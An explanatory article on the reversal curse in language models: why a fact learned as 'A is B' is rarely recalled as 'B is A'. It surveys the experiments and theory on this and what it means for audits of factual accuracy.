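# The reversal curse and derived-fact failures in language models, and what they mean for audits of factual accuracy

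## What are reversed and derived questions?

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They are the core of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to look up facts such as who wrote a song, when a law took effect or how old a politician is. A *direct question* asks for a fact in the order in which the model's training text states it. A *reverse question* asks for the same fact in the opposite order. A *derived question* asks for something that follows from stated facts, even if no text states it.

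A person who has learned that Paris is the capital of France can usually also name the country whose capital is Paris. But in 2023 researchers reported that a language model trained on "A is B" may fail when given B and asked for A, a failure they named the *reversal curse*. The way models learn from text gives reason to suspect such a failure.

### Learning from one sentence

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The examples below treat each word as one token. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example "Mary had a little lamb". Given "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the numbers inside the model, its *weights*,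 so that "had" becomes a little more probable after "Mary". It then does the same with "Mary had", and so on through a very large amount of text.

The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower probability means a larger penalty. In *Next-token prediction*, the machine-learning writer Raschka gives penalties of about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. At every position the model can use only the tokens to the left, because a mask hides the later ones.

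Now take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented this composer and his work so that no model could have met them before. Five words give four predictions:

| Text so far | Word to predict |
|---|---|
| Uriah | Hawthorne |
| Uriah Hawthorne | composed |
| Uriah Hawthorne composed | Abyssal |
| Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal | Melodies |

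The last two rows train the model to produce the title after the name, but no row trains it to produce the name after the title. The model is trained to produce "Hawthorne", but only after "Uriah", before the title appears.

Answering a question is the same kind of prediction. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends where an answer should begin. If training has gone well, "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is probable after that. To answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", a model must give a high probability to "Uriah" after a text that contains the title. Training raised P(title | name), the probability of the title given the name, but answering the question requires a high P(name | title). According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the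 Reversal Curse* (2026), the forward sentence does not directly reinforce this second prediction. Training in one direction could in principle still help in the other, because all of a model's predictions use the same weights, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Raschka points out that next-token training does not label any statement as true or false, as do Jurafsky and Martin. A model with no good continuation for a question still assigns probabilities and produces words, so it may give the wrong name in a fluent sentence.

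### Five questions from four facts

It is easier to sort questions once the facts have a fixed form. Computer scientists often write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, a format that W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), an introduction to a web standard for data, calls a triple. Here are four triples, all fictitious:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Uriah Hawthorne | composed | *Abyssal Melodies* |
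| Uriah Hawthorne | studied under | Ilse Varga |
| Uriah Hawthorne | was born on | 14 November 1958 |
| Ilse Varga | was born on | 9 May 1931 |

Suppose that the training text states each fact in the order of its row. Then the table supports questions such as these:

| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What did Uriah Hawthorne compose? | *Abyssal Melodies* |
| Reverse | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*? | Uriah Hawthorne |
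| Derived: comparison | Who was born first, Uriah Hawthorne or Ilse Varga? | Ilse Varga |
| Derived: two-hop | When was Uriah Hawthorne's teacher born? | 9 May 1931 |
| Derived: computed answer | How old was Uriah Hawthorne on 1 March 2026? | 67 |

Whether a question is direct or reverse depends on how the training text words the fact, not on the triple alone. If the text had read "*Abyssal Melodies* is by Uriah Hawthorne", the two labels would be swapped. The W3C primer contains both "the Mona Lisa was created by Leonardo da Vinci" and "Leonardo da Vinci is the creator of the Mona Lisa". The order may matter a good deal for a language model, though it hardly matters for a database, where a program can look up a triple from either end. An outsider who cannot see the training text has to guess which order was more common.

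Some facts also make poor reverse questions. "Who was born on 14 November 1958?" has many correct answers, so a model that names somebody other than Hawthorne has not necessarily failed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoid this problem in *Physics of Language Models* by adding details, and their example of "inverse search" gives both a birth date and a birthplace and asks for the person. A fair reverse question needs a description that fits only one answer, or a marking scheme that accepts every correct one.

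A comparison question requires knowing the same attribute of two entities. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) gives the example of whether Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln was born first. Guessing between the two names is right half the time, which makes a weak model look better than it is. Allen-Zhu and Li add a simpler kind of derived question that needs only one fact, which they call classification. An example is whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. For Hawthorne, who was born in November, the answer is no.

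A *two-hop question* needs one fact to find an entity and a second fact about that entity. The entity in the middle, here Ilse Varga, is the *bridge entity*, and the question never names her. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. A two-hop question can also contain a reversed question. The first hop of "When was the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* born?" is reversed because the model must get from the title to the composer's name. A model could answer incorrectly because it failed to reverse the first fact or because it failed to combine the two facts, and the wrong answer alone does not show which.

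A *computed answer* applies a calculation or a rule to facts. Hawthorne was born in 1958, but on 1 March 2026 he is 67, not 68, because his birthday is still eight months away. The rule for ages includes a condition, whether the birthday has passed, and most rules for taxes and doses have conditions too. People easily mistake computed answers such as ages for facts. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), which uses triples to test what models have learned, gives "Tiger Woods, age, 45" as an example. That triple was correct for only one year. His date of birth doesn't change, and his current age has to be calculated from it and today's date.

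Invented people are also useful because a model that answers a derived question about a celebrity may have combined the facts, or it may have used a *shortcut*, repeating an answer that was already in its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li work with made-up biographies for this reason, since nobody can search all of a model's internet text for every equivalent of "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?"

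### Where the facts come from

All of this assumed that the model had learned the four facts in training. A *stored fact* is one that the model holds in its weights and that does not appear in the prompt. A *supplied fact* appears in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. If a user pastes in Hawthorne's biography and then asks who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the question concerns a supplied fact, because the biography contains the answer. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes text that the user puts in the prompt from text that a search step retrieves and inserts, but in both cases the model can read the fact instead of recalling it.

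Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting doesn't change the weights, so a supplied fact is available only while it remains in the text the model is processing. Facts stored in the weights persist, but they also go out of date. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, discusses the conflicts that result when the weights and the prompt contain different versions of a fact. It can be hard to tell from the outside which source an answer came from. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) defines anything the input text entails as contextual knowledge and everything else as parametric, meaning that it comes from the weights. This definition puts a memorised date and a fresh inference from two stored facts in the same class, although the difference between them is what matters for derived questions.

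*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of texts. It changes the model's weights, so anything the model learns this way becomes a stored fact. Companies fine-tune models to follow instructions or to work in a specialist field such as law. Researchers can also use fine-tuning to teach a model a few invented facts in one order only, then ask about them in the reverse order.

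*Thinking*, also known as chain of thought, is text that a model writes for itself before it answers. It matters for derived questions because once the model has written "Hawthorne studied under Ilse Varga", it can use that sentence in its next prediction much as it would use a supplied fact. Without thinking, the model has to get from the question to the date in a single step. OpenAI lets developers set how much its models think, from "none" to "max", but some current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, reject "none", so an outside tester cannot always compare a model's answers with and without thinking. The thinking itself is also hidden from developers.

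Assistants can also use *tools*, which are outside programs that the model can call. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes an arrangement in which the model determines when a request needs a tool and writes a structured call, a computer runs the tool, and the model receives the result as text. A search tool can supply facts that the model would otherwise have to recall from what it has stored, and a code tool can do the arithmetic. Neither helps if the model never calls it, and a code tool that calculates correctly will still return the wrong age if it receives the wrong date of birth.

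### Why the order matters to a user

People ask about a fact starting from the part they already know. A concertgoer with a programme has the composer's name and may ask for a list of works, while someone who heard the last minute of a piece on the radio may have only the title and ask who composed it. Both want the same fact, and neither knows in which order the training text gave it. The order usually matters less for famous facts, because many people have written them down in many ways. Berglund and colleagues point out that such repetition can mask the reversal curse, and that texts will seldom state some facts about rarely mentioned people and things in the reverse order. Users are also least able to check those facts from memory.

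Much the same is true of derived questions. Most people who want a date of birth need it to work out something else, such as whether somebody is old enough for a pension or which of two relatives is older.

### What an audit of factual accuracy is

*AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. The auditors may work for the company that built the system if they are adequately separate from the team that engineered it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) adds that an audit should be systematic and based on evidence.

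In an audit of factual accuracy, the target is a particular assistant in a particular configuration (the model version, the level of thinking, and whether it has search). The expectation might be that it answers at least 95 per cent of questions in some field correctly. The evidence is a set of questions with known answers and a count of the right replies, wrong replies, and *abstentions*, in which the model declines to answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of the leading AI companies, says every audit report should state its scope and the conditions under which its conclusion is valid. For a test of facts, one such condition is the form of the questions. An auditor can ask only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, and a conclusion about the rest is sound only if they resemble the ones in the test.

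Suppose an assistant answers 95 per cent of direct questions correctly. If its errors on different facts are independent, it will recall both facts behind a two-hop question about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so its two-hop score should be somewhat lower even if it combines facts perfectly. A score of 50 per cent would suggest that it has trouble combining them. No similar calculation predicts its score on reverse questions. A person who answered 95 of 100 questions in one direction could probably answer most of them in the other, but next-token training doesn't guarantee that a model can. The *reversal gap* is accuracy on direct questions minus accuracy on reverse questions about the same facts, and an auditor who asks only direct questions cannot measure it.

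## Do models trained on "A is B" learn that B is A?

When the training text states a fact in only one order, language models have generally failed to learn it in the other. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the training text themselves, so they knew which order it used. Berglund and colleagues also found a gap between the two orders in GPT-4's answers about real celebrities and their parents, but they could not see GPT-4's training text and call their conclusions from that test tentative.

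### An experiment with invented people

Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of fictitious people. They intended each description to fit only one person, and they randomly divided the people into three groups of 30. In the first group, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". For the third group, both orders appeared, in separate documents.

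Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order its group allowed, which made 3,600 documents of about a sentence each. Paraphrasing never changed the order. No test questions covered the third group. Its purpose was to let the model learn that facts of this kind often appear in both orders, which it could perhaps apply to the other 60 people.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on all the documents and tested it with ten prompts per fact, in wordings that the training text had not used. An answer counted only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

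| Order in the training text | Direct questions correct | Reverse questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The direct questions in the row with the 50 per cent score ask for a whole description, which is harder to match word for word than a name, so it is fairer to compare questions that ask for the same kind of answer. When the question gave a description and asked for a name, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time if the description came first in the text, and never if the name came first. When the question gave a name and asked for a description, it was right 50.0 per cent of the time if the name came first and 0.1 per cent if the description did. A model that picked one of a group's 30 names at random would have been right about 3 per cent of the time.

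A result of zero could have come from a faulty set-up, so the researchers varied it. They tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and a range of settings on Meta's Llama-7b. They also built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. After training on this larger set, the smallest GPT-3 correctly answered 99.9 per cent of the direct questions about description-first facts and none of the reverse questions. Reverse accuracy stayed close to zero at every size of GPT-3. These models are now old, but later research, such as *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, still describes the failure as a basic one in language models.

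### Was the right name any more likely?

A count of correct answers reflects only the model's first choice. Suppose training raised the probability of "Daphne Barrington" after "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" from one in 30,000 to one in 300. The model would have learned a good deal about the reverse direction, but it would still give another answer and score zero.

Berglund and colleagues looked for such a hidden improvement by measuring the probability that the model gave to the correct name, whether or not it was the first choice. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they put the description into ten different prompts and averaged the log probability of the correct name across them. They did the same for a wrong name chosen at random. If training on "A is B" had taught the model anything about who fits description B, the correct name should have had a higher average than the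 wrong one.

The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3 three times each, and two statistical tests found no significant difference between the probabilities of the correct names and random ones in any of the 12 runs. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct names and −10.28 for the random ones, which correspond to probabilities of about one in 35,000 and one in 29,000. In 11 of the 12 runs, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, so there is no sign of a small benefit that a larger sample might confirm.

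This is stronger evidence than the wrong answers, which could have other causes. The model may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may tend to answer questions about unfamiliar people with a famous name. Neither would explain why the correct name was no more likely than a random one. However, the test covered only names, not descriptions, and only 30 facts, so it could have missed a very small effect. Berglund and colleagues also point out that no test of this sort can show directly what a model has deduced, since models learn to predict what people would write, which may differ from what follows logically.

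### Reversed instructions and supplied facts

The word "is" could explain part of the failure. When Berglund, Tong and colleagues introduced their paper in a forum post, *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a reader objected that many sentences with "is" do not reverse. For example, "H2O is a molecule" makes sense, but "a molecule is H2O" does not. A model trained on many such sentences might reasonably not infer the reverse. One of the researchers replied that a merely cautious model should still give the correct name a somewhat higher probability than before, and the likelihood test had found no increase.

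Another of their experiments used instructions instead of "A is B" statements. The researchers wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". They trained one set of models on instructions that put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>") and another set on instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also included the plain question followed by its answer, to show the models how to carry out an instruction. The researchers then asked the models the other 100 questions.

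Llama-1 models of three sizes gave the required answer more than 80 per cent of the time when trained on question-first instructions, but less than 7 per cent of the time when trained on answer-first instructions. Berglund and colleagues attributed even those few correct answers to chance, because a model can sometimes be right by repeating another trained answer that suits the topic. Both kinds of instruction mean the same thing, and neither states that two things are identical.

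The same models that fail to reverse stored facts can reverse a fact given in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained three worked examples and a statement about an invented person, and the model had to give the statement in the other order. Three of the four sizes of GPT-3 were right every time. The smallest was right every time in one direction and 96.7 per cent of the time in the other. An assistant with a search tool should therefore have little trouble with reverse questions, if a search for B finds a page that names A.

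### Models trained from scratch

A model might store facts it learns only in fine-tuning less reliably than facts from its original training, and it might have difficulty producing an invented name that it had not seen before fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li removed both doubts by training models from scratch on text they had written themselves.

The training text consisted of biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city, and began with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The most useful versions of the data had five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in shuffled order. After further training on questions about half of the people, models trained on these versions answered direct questions about the other half with about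 97 per cent accuracy, so the facts were in the weights.

Allen-Zhu and Li then set ten reverse tasks, ranging from the vaguest, which gave only a birth date, to the easiest, which gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. For half of the people, the training included these reverse questions with their answers, so the models had many examples of how to answer one. The test used the other half, whose biographies the models had learned but whose reverse questions they had never seen.

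Accuracy was close to zero on every task, including the easiest. It stayed there when the models learned the biographies and the questions together instead of one after the other, and when Allen-Zhu and Li used 50 times as much data and models more than five times as large. The training data included example reverse questions about 50,000 people, so a model that had the reverse facts available and lacked only the ability to express them should have learned to do so from those examples.

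The researchers also made four versions of the data in which some or all of the attributes came before the name. In one, a biography opened with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and ended with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger." Models trained on these versions did better at finding the name, so a model of this size could learn the tasks. But as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, the questions were no longer reverse questions, because the text had stated the facts in the same order as the questions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* compares several training methods and reports a similar result, that models could reverse a fact only if training had required them to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for.

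Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9 per cent of the time and the preceding one 0.8 per cent of the time. With the Bible, it could find the preceding verse by writing down the given verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This worked because Bible texts print numbers beside the verses. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained, so these results are weaker evidence than those from invented biographies.

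### Tracing the effect of a training text

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same pattern with a different method. An influence function estimates how much a particular training text affects the probability that a model gives to a particular answer, without retraining the model. They applied it to models of up to 52 billion weights after their original training, a stage that fine-tuning experiments do not examine.

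The researchers first noticed that the texts with the most influence on "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the man. They then wrote test sentences about an invented country, Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. When a prompt asked for Astrobia's first president, sentences that named the office before Pfaff strongly influenced the answer "Zorald Pfaff", however they were worded. Sentences that put Pfaff first had much less influence, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change it. The reversed sentences therefore made the model slightly more likely to write his name, but did not teach it that he was president.

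The effect also appeared in translation. The most influential texts for translating English into Mandarin mostly had the English before the Mandarin, and swapping the order cut their influence to a tenth or less, though the content was identical. Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions describe small changes around a model's final weights and might miss less direct learning over the whole of training. However, the models trained from scratch, which went through the whole of training, also failed.

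### Did the format of the training data cause it?

One of the best-known objections concerns how Berglund and colleagues formatted their data. OpenAI's fine-tuning service took each example as a prompt and a completion, and the researchers had split their sentences between the two. In *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, Mayne (2023) argued for leaving the prompt empty and putting the whole sentence in the completion. With this format, he reported better results on a reverse question about an invented book that his training text attributed to Tom Cruise.

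According to the paper's appendix, the training covered the prompts as well as the completions, and one of the researchers repeated this in the forum discussion, so the objection doesn't apply. If the service had trained the model only on the completions, and every name had been in a prompt, the model would have had no practice in producing the names, and its later failure to produce them would be little evidence about reversal. Practice on the prompts probably wouldn't help much anyway, because in a name-first sentence the model predicts the name before it has seen the description.

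The researcher also replied that Mayne had used only one name. Training on sentences about Tom Cruise may make a model more likely to answer "Tom Cruise" to any question. Ruling this out would require asking the model about other invented books and checking that it did not credit them to Cruise too. Another participant in the discussion understood from Mayne's post that the method had worked for Cruise but not for Uriah Hawthorne, whose name was new to the model, which would fit this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained on whole documents, as Mayne recommended, and found the same failure. So did Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, who fine-tuned six chat models on the invented people of Berglund and colleagues. When the training text put the name first, their models scored over 90 per cent on direct questions and under 4 per cent on reverse ones.

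### Don't real documents give both orders?

Forum readers also doubted whether the experiments resembled real training text, where a fact usually appears many times. One of them argued that if people cared who the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, was, they would write about it and models would learn it, and that if nobody cares, the failure does no harm. One of the researchers wrote that text presents many facts in both directions and that the curse is "likely not a big deal in practice". Another answered that some facts, such as recent discoveries, matter a great deal before many people have written about them.

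This disagreement is about how often users will run into the failure. It doesn't affect the experimental result, because the experiments tested facts that appeared in only one order in the training text.

It can be hard to tell whether a document states a fact in both orders. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a passage in which one sentence says that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, and a second begins "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova later became". The second sentence puts the description before the name, so one might expect a model to learn the reverse fact from it.

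In one version of their biography data, Allen-Zhu and Li put the full name at the start of every sentence and shuffled the sentences. From the second sentence onwards, the name therefore always followed at least one fact about the person. Models trained on this version still scored close to zero on reverse questions, probably because a model can predict the name by repeating it from the first sentence, without connecting it to the person's birth date or university. Accuracy improved only in the versions that put some attributes before the first appearance of the name. Encyclopedia articles and official biographies mostly open with the name, so a long article about a little-known person may help a model less with reverse questions than one short sentence elsewhere that starts with what the person did.

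### Multiple-choice questions

Lin and colleagues revisited the experiment partly because of its data format, but also because they suspected that models might have learned the reverse fact and be unable to produce it unaided. To test this, they asked each question both as an open question and with four options, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The table shows the range of scores across their six models, which had between 7 and 13 billion weights.

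| Question | Name first in the text | Description first in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Open, direct | 92–97 | 85–94 |
| Open, reverse | 0–4 | 5–11 |
| Multiple choice, direct | 65–75 | 22–31 |
| Multiple choice, reverse | 65–78 | 24–28 |

(The open scores measure how many of the expected words appear in the reply, so a reply can score a few points without being right.)

On multiple-choice questions, models trained on name-first text did as well in reverse as they did on direct questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models do learn that A and B are the same person, and that the reversal curse is a weakness in recalling facts backwards. The results in the right-hand column are stranger, because models trained on description-first text almost always named the person when asked an open question but did no better than guessing when the correct name was one of four options.

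To find out how the models chose, the researchers asked four of them to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before answering. That fact began with a name in 70 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Lin and colleagues call this a "thinking bias" towards names, and it explains the results in both columns. Given a description and four names, a model trained on name-first sentences can take each name in turn, recall its description and look for a match. If the training text put the description first, the model can't reliably recall the description from the name. In one example, the training text said that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne. Although Hawthorne was among the options, the model wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton and chose him.

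The multiple-choice successes don't contradict the likelihood test, where the model saw a description and no names and had to get from the description to the name without help. A list of options turns the reverse question into several direct ones. Lin and colleagues are right that the models can use a fact learned in one direction to answer questions in both, but the models could do so only when the options included the answer. Someone who asks an assistant who composed a piece usually has no candidates to offer. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a model look much better at reverse questions than it will be for its users. It can also make a model look worse at direct questions, as it did with the description-first facts.

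### How people compare

People recall pairs about equally well in either direction, and "A is B" resembles a pair more than a list. Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* reviewed the experiments on pairs and found that only some showed a significant difference between the two directions. People have more trouble recalling lists backwards. Few can recite the alphabet from Z to A at normal speed, and *How do we perform backward serial recall?* (Norris, Hall and Gathercole, 2019) found that people took considerably longer to recall a list of digits in reverse. *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists* (Kahana and Caplan, 2002) found an advantage for forward recall when there were three or more words.

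Those studies might overstate people's ability to reverse what they learn, because people can rehearse a pair in both directions while learning it. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, taught volunteers to match pictures in one direction and arranged the task so that the reverse match was wrong. The volunteers did worse on the trials where a reversed association would mislead them, which suggests that they had formed one anyway. Pigeons in an earlier version of the task had shown no such effect. *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference* reports brain scans of people and monkeys that had learned that one stimulus followed another. People showed surprise when the pairing was broken in either direction, while monkeys showed it only in the direction they had learned.

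## Why is a fact learned in only one direction?

A fact is learned in only one direction partly because of the training rule. The sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" trains a model to produce "Bob" after "Alice", but not "Alice" after "Bob". Berglund and colleagues mostly left the explanation to later research, but they called each weight update "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction and not on any the model may have to make later.

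This doesn't explain why the model doesn't also learn the reverse fact as a side effect of changes to the weights that all its predictions share. Some researchers think this side effect is nearly impossible in these models, while others have found conditions in which it occurs.

### One-way entries in a look-up table

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of language models, found the failure unsurprising. In a 2023 Twitter thread, he compared a stored fact to an entry in a look-up table, using the example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. An early part of the model copies "Tom" to the position of "Cruise", so the whole name is in one place. A later unit responds to that combination by raising the score of "Mary" and passing on "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" for the positions that follow.

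The reverse fact would need a unit that responds to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and raises the score of "Tom". A unit responds to one name through its input weights and raises the score of another through its output weights, so the forward and reverse entries use different weights, and training on one gives no signal to the other. This also explains why models can easily reverse a fact supplied in the prompt. If the sentence about Cruise is there, the model can copy his name from it without a table entry.

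Nanda based his account on how the models work rather than on an experiment, but later findings fit it. Researchers can edit a single fact in a model's weights, and according to the research review in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), such an edit may change the answer to the direct question but not to the reverse question. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examined the internal activity of models that had learned, through a different training method, to answer in both directions. If such a model stored each fact once, its activity for a fact and for the reverse of that fact should have been unusually similar. The two were far apart, as if the model had stored a second entry. The comparison covered only 20 facts, and a follow-up test could detect only simple, linear links between the entries.

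### Which weights change

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved a version of the look-up account for very small models. In the simplest case, the model is a grid of numbers with a column for each word it can read and a row for each word it can produce. Training on the fact that Alice's husband is Bob raises the entry in Alice's column and Bob's row. The score for "Alice" after a text about Bob is a different entry, in Bob's column and Alice's row, which this training does not raise.

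They then proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, assuming three-token sentences and weights that start at zero. Transformers are the kind of network behind nearly all language models, and large models have dozens of layers. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, but the probability of the reverse answer never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so the model does no better than picking a token at random.

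The training data in this proof also contains other pairs in both directions, but these don't teach the model that the two relations are inverses, because each name has its own column and training on other names changes other columns. A masked model learns to fill in hidden words, so it is trained in the missing direction when "Alice" is hidden. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves that this training strengthens the link from Bob to Alice.

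Zhu and colleagues checked their prediction on a 24-layer model with an invented vocabulary of 800 tokens. They trained it on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. The scores linking each name to its partner became large in every trained direction and stayed near zero in the untrained ones. The same mathematics also predicts a failure on two-hop questions. Training separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" does not raise the score of C after A unless the model first writes B.

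### Two couples in a grid

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, also analyse a one-layer transformer. The main difference is that their grid, W, is the product of two other matrices, and training adjusts those two instead of W itself. A change made for one entry can therefore affect others as a side effect.

A question in this model consists of a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband". Ma and colleagues fix the model's attention so that both count equally. Apart from a constant factor of one half, the score of a candidate answer y is then

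score(y) = W[y, name] + W[y, relation]

where W[y, name] is the entry in the candidate's row and the name's column. They represent "wife" by the vector for "husband" with its sign reversed. A question about a wife therefore subtracts the "husband" column instead of adding it.

Many different grids would give the correct answer to every direct question. To find out which one training produces, Ma and colleagues use a result from *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025). Under certain conditions, gradient descent, the usual training procedure of many small corrections, moves towards the grid with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those in which each trained answer scores at least 1 higher than every other answer. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is small when the entries are small and the columns repeat a few patterns.

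Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and the model trains only on "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Carol's husband is Dan". The coefficients in the proof then give the following grid, multiplied here by 12 to remove the fractions:

| Candidate answer | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
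| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scores for "Who is Alice's husband?" are the sum of the "Alice" and "husband" columns. Bob scores 9 and everyone else scores −3, so the model answers correctly. The scores for "Who is Bob's wife?" are the "Bob" column minus the "husband" column. Alice and Carol both score 2, while Bob and Dan score −2, so the model has learned that the answer is one of the wives, but not which one.

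The lower left block, where the husbands' rows meet the wives' columns, contains the direct facts. The reverse facts would have to be in the upper right block, where every entry is zero. Ma and colleagues prove that, for two or more couples, the correct wife ties with all the others, provided that only one grid has the smallest norm.

### The identity bridge

Their remedy is to add a statement such as "The name of Alice is Alice" for every person in the data. They call these statements an *identity bridge*, a technique other researchers introduced for two-hop questions. The statements contain no information about who is married to whom, so it is surprising that they help.

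The reason lies in the nuclear norm. Let g be the lead that the right wife has over a wrong one when the question names the husband. Training on direct facts requires a lead of 1 for the right husband when the question names the wife, and requires nothing else. The leads then form this small matrix:

| | Question names the wife | Question names the husband |
|---|---|---|
| Right wife's lead | 0 | g |
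| Right husband's lead | 1 | 0 |

Its nuclear norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is zero. Any knowledge of the reverse fact would only add to the total. The identity statements add two requirements, because a question that names Alice must now be able to bring out "Alice", and the same goes for Bob. Both zeros become ones:

| | Question names the wife | Question names the husband |
|---|---|---|
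| Right wife's lead | 1 | g |
| Right husband's lead | 1 | 1 |

For g up to 1, the norm is now √(4 + (1 − g)²). It falls from about 2.24 when g is zero to exactly 2 when g is 1, so filling in the reverse fact makes the matrix simpler. The rest of the grid lowers g somewhat, and for two couples the full calculation gives a lead of about 0.44. Ma and colleagues prove that the right wife has a positive lead over every other candidate for any number of couples. In an experiment with ten pairs, a one-layer model trained on the identity statements answered all the reverse questions correctly, while a model trained without them barely improved.

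This would not happen if training favoured the grid with the smallest sum of squared entries. Any nonzero g increases that sum, so the reverse entry would stay at zero with or without the identity statements.

### How much depends on the opposite vectors?

Treating "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband" looks like a convenient assumption. The two-couple example shows what it contributes. With the identity statements included, the scores for a question about Bob are:

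| Candidate answer | "Bob" column alone | After subtracting "husband" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.14 | 0.86 |
| Carol | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| Bob | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| Dan | −0.14 | −1.14 |

Alice scores 0.44 higher than Carol in both columns, so the link between Bob and Alice does not depend on the vector for "wife". But without that vector Bob scores highest, so the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob. The opposite vector moves the answer from the husbands to the wives. The theorem therefore assumes that the model already has a usable representation of "wife" as the inverse of "husband", presumably from its earlier training. The negative result assumes only that the vector for "wife" does not itself favour Alice or Carol, in which case they tie without the identity statements.

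The assumption that inverse relations have opposite vectors is best read as a simplification. Ma and colleagues justify it by citing older research on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". That research shows that some relations correspond to consistent directions, but not that inverse relations have opposite ones. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for constant offsets between the representations of people in models trained on family relations, and found them only for husbands and wives.

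### The test on a pretrained model

Ma and colleagues also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights. They paired real first names at random to make 100 couples and fine-tuned the model on three kinds of question:

| Question | Trained answer |
|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob |
| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob |

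The first kind appeared six times for each couple. The test question was "The wife of Bob is?". A model trained only on the direct facts got none right, while a model trained on the three kinds above got nearly 50 per cent right. Guessing at random among the 100 wives would get 1 per cent right. A second task with parents and children gave about the same result.

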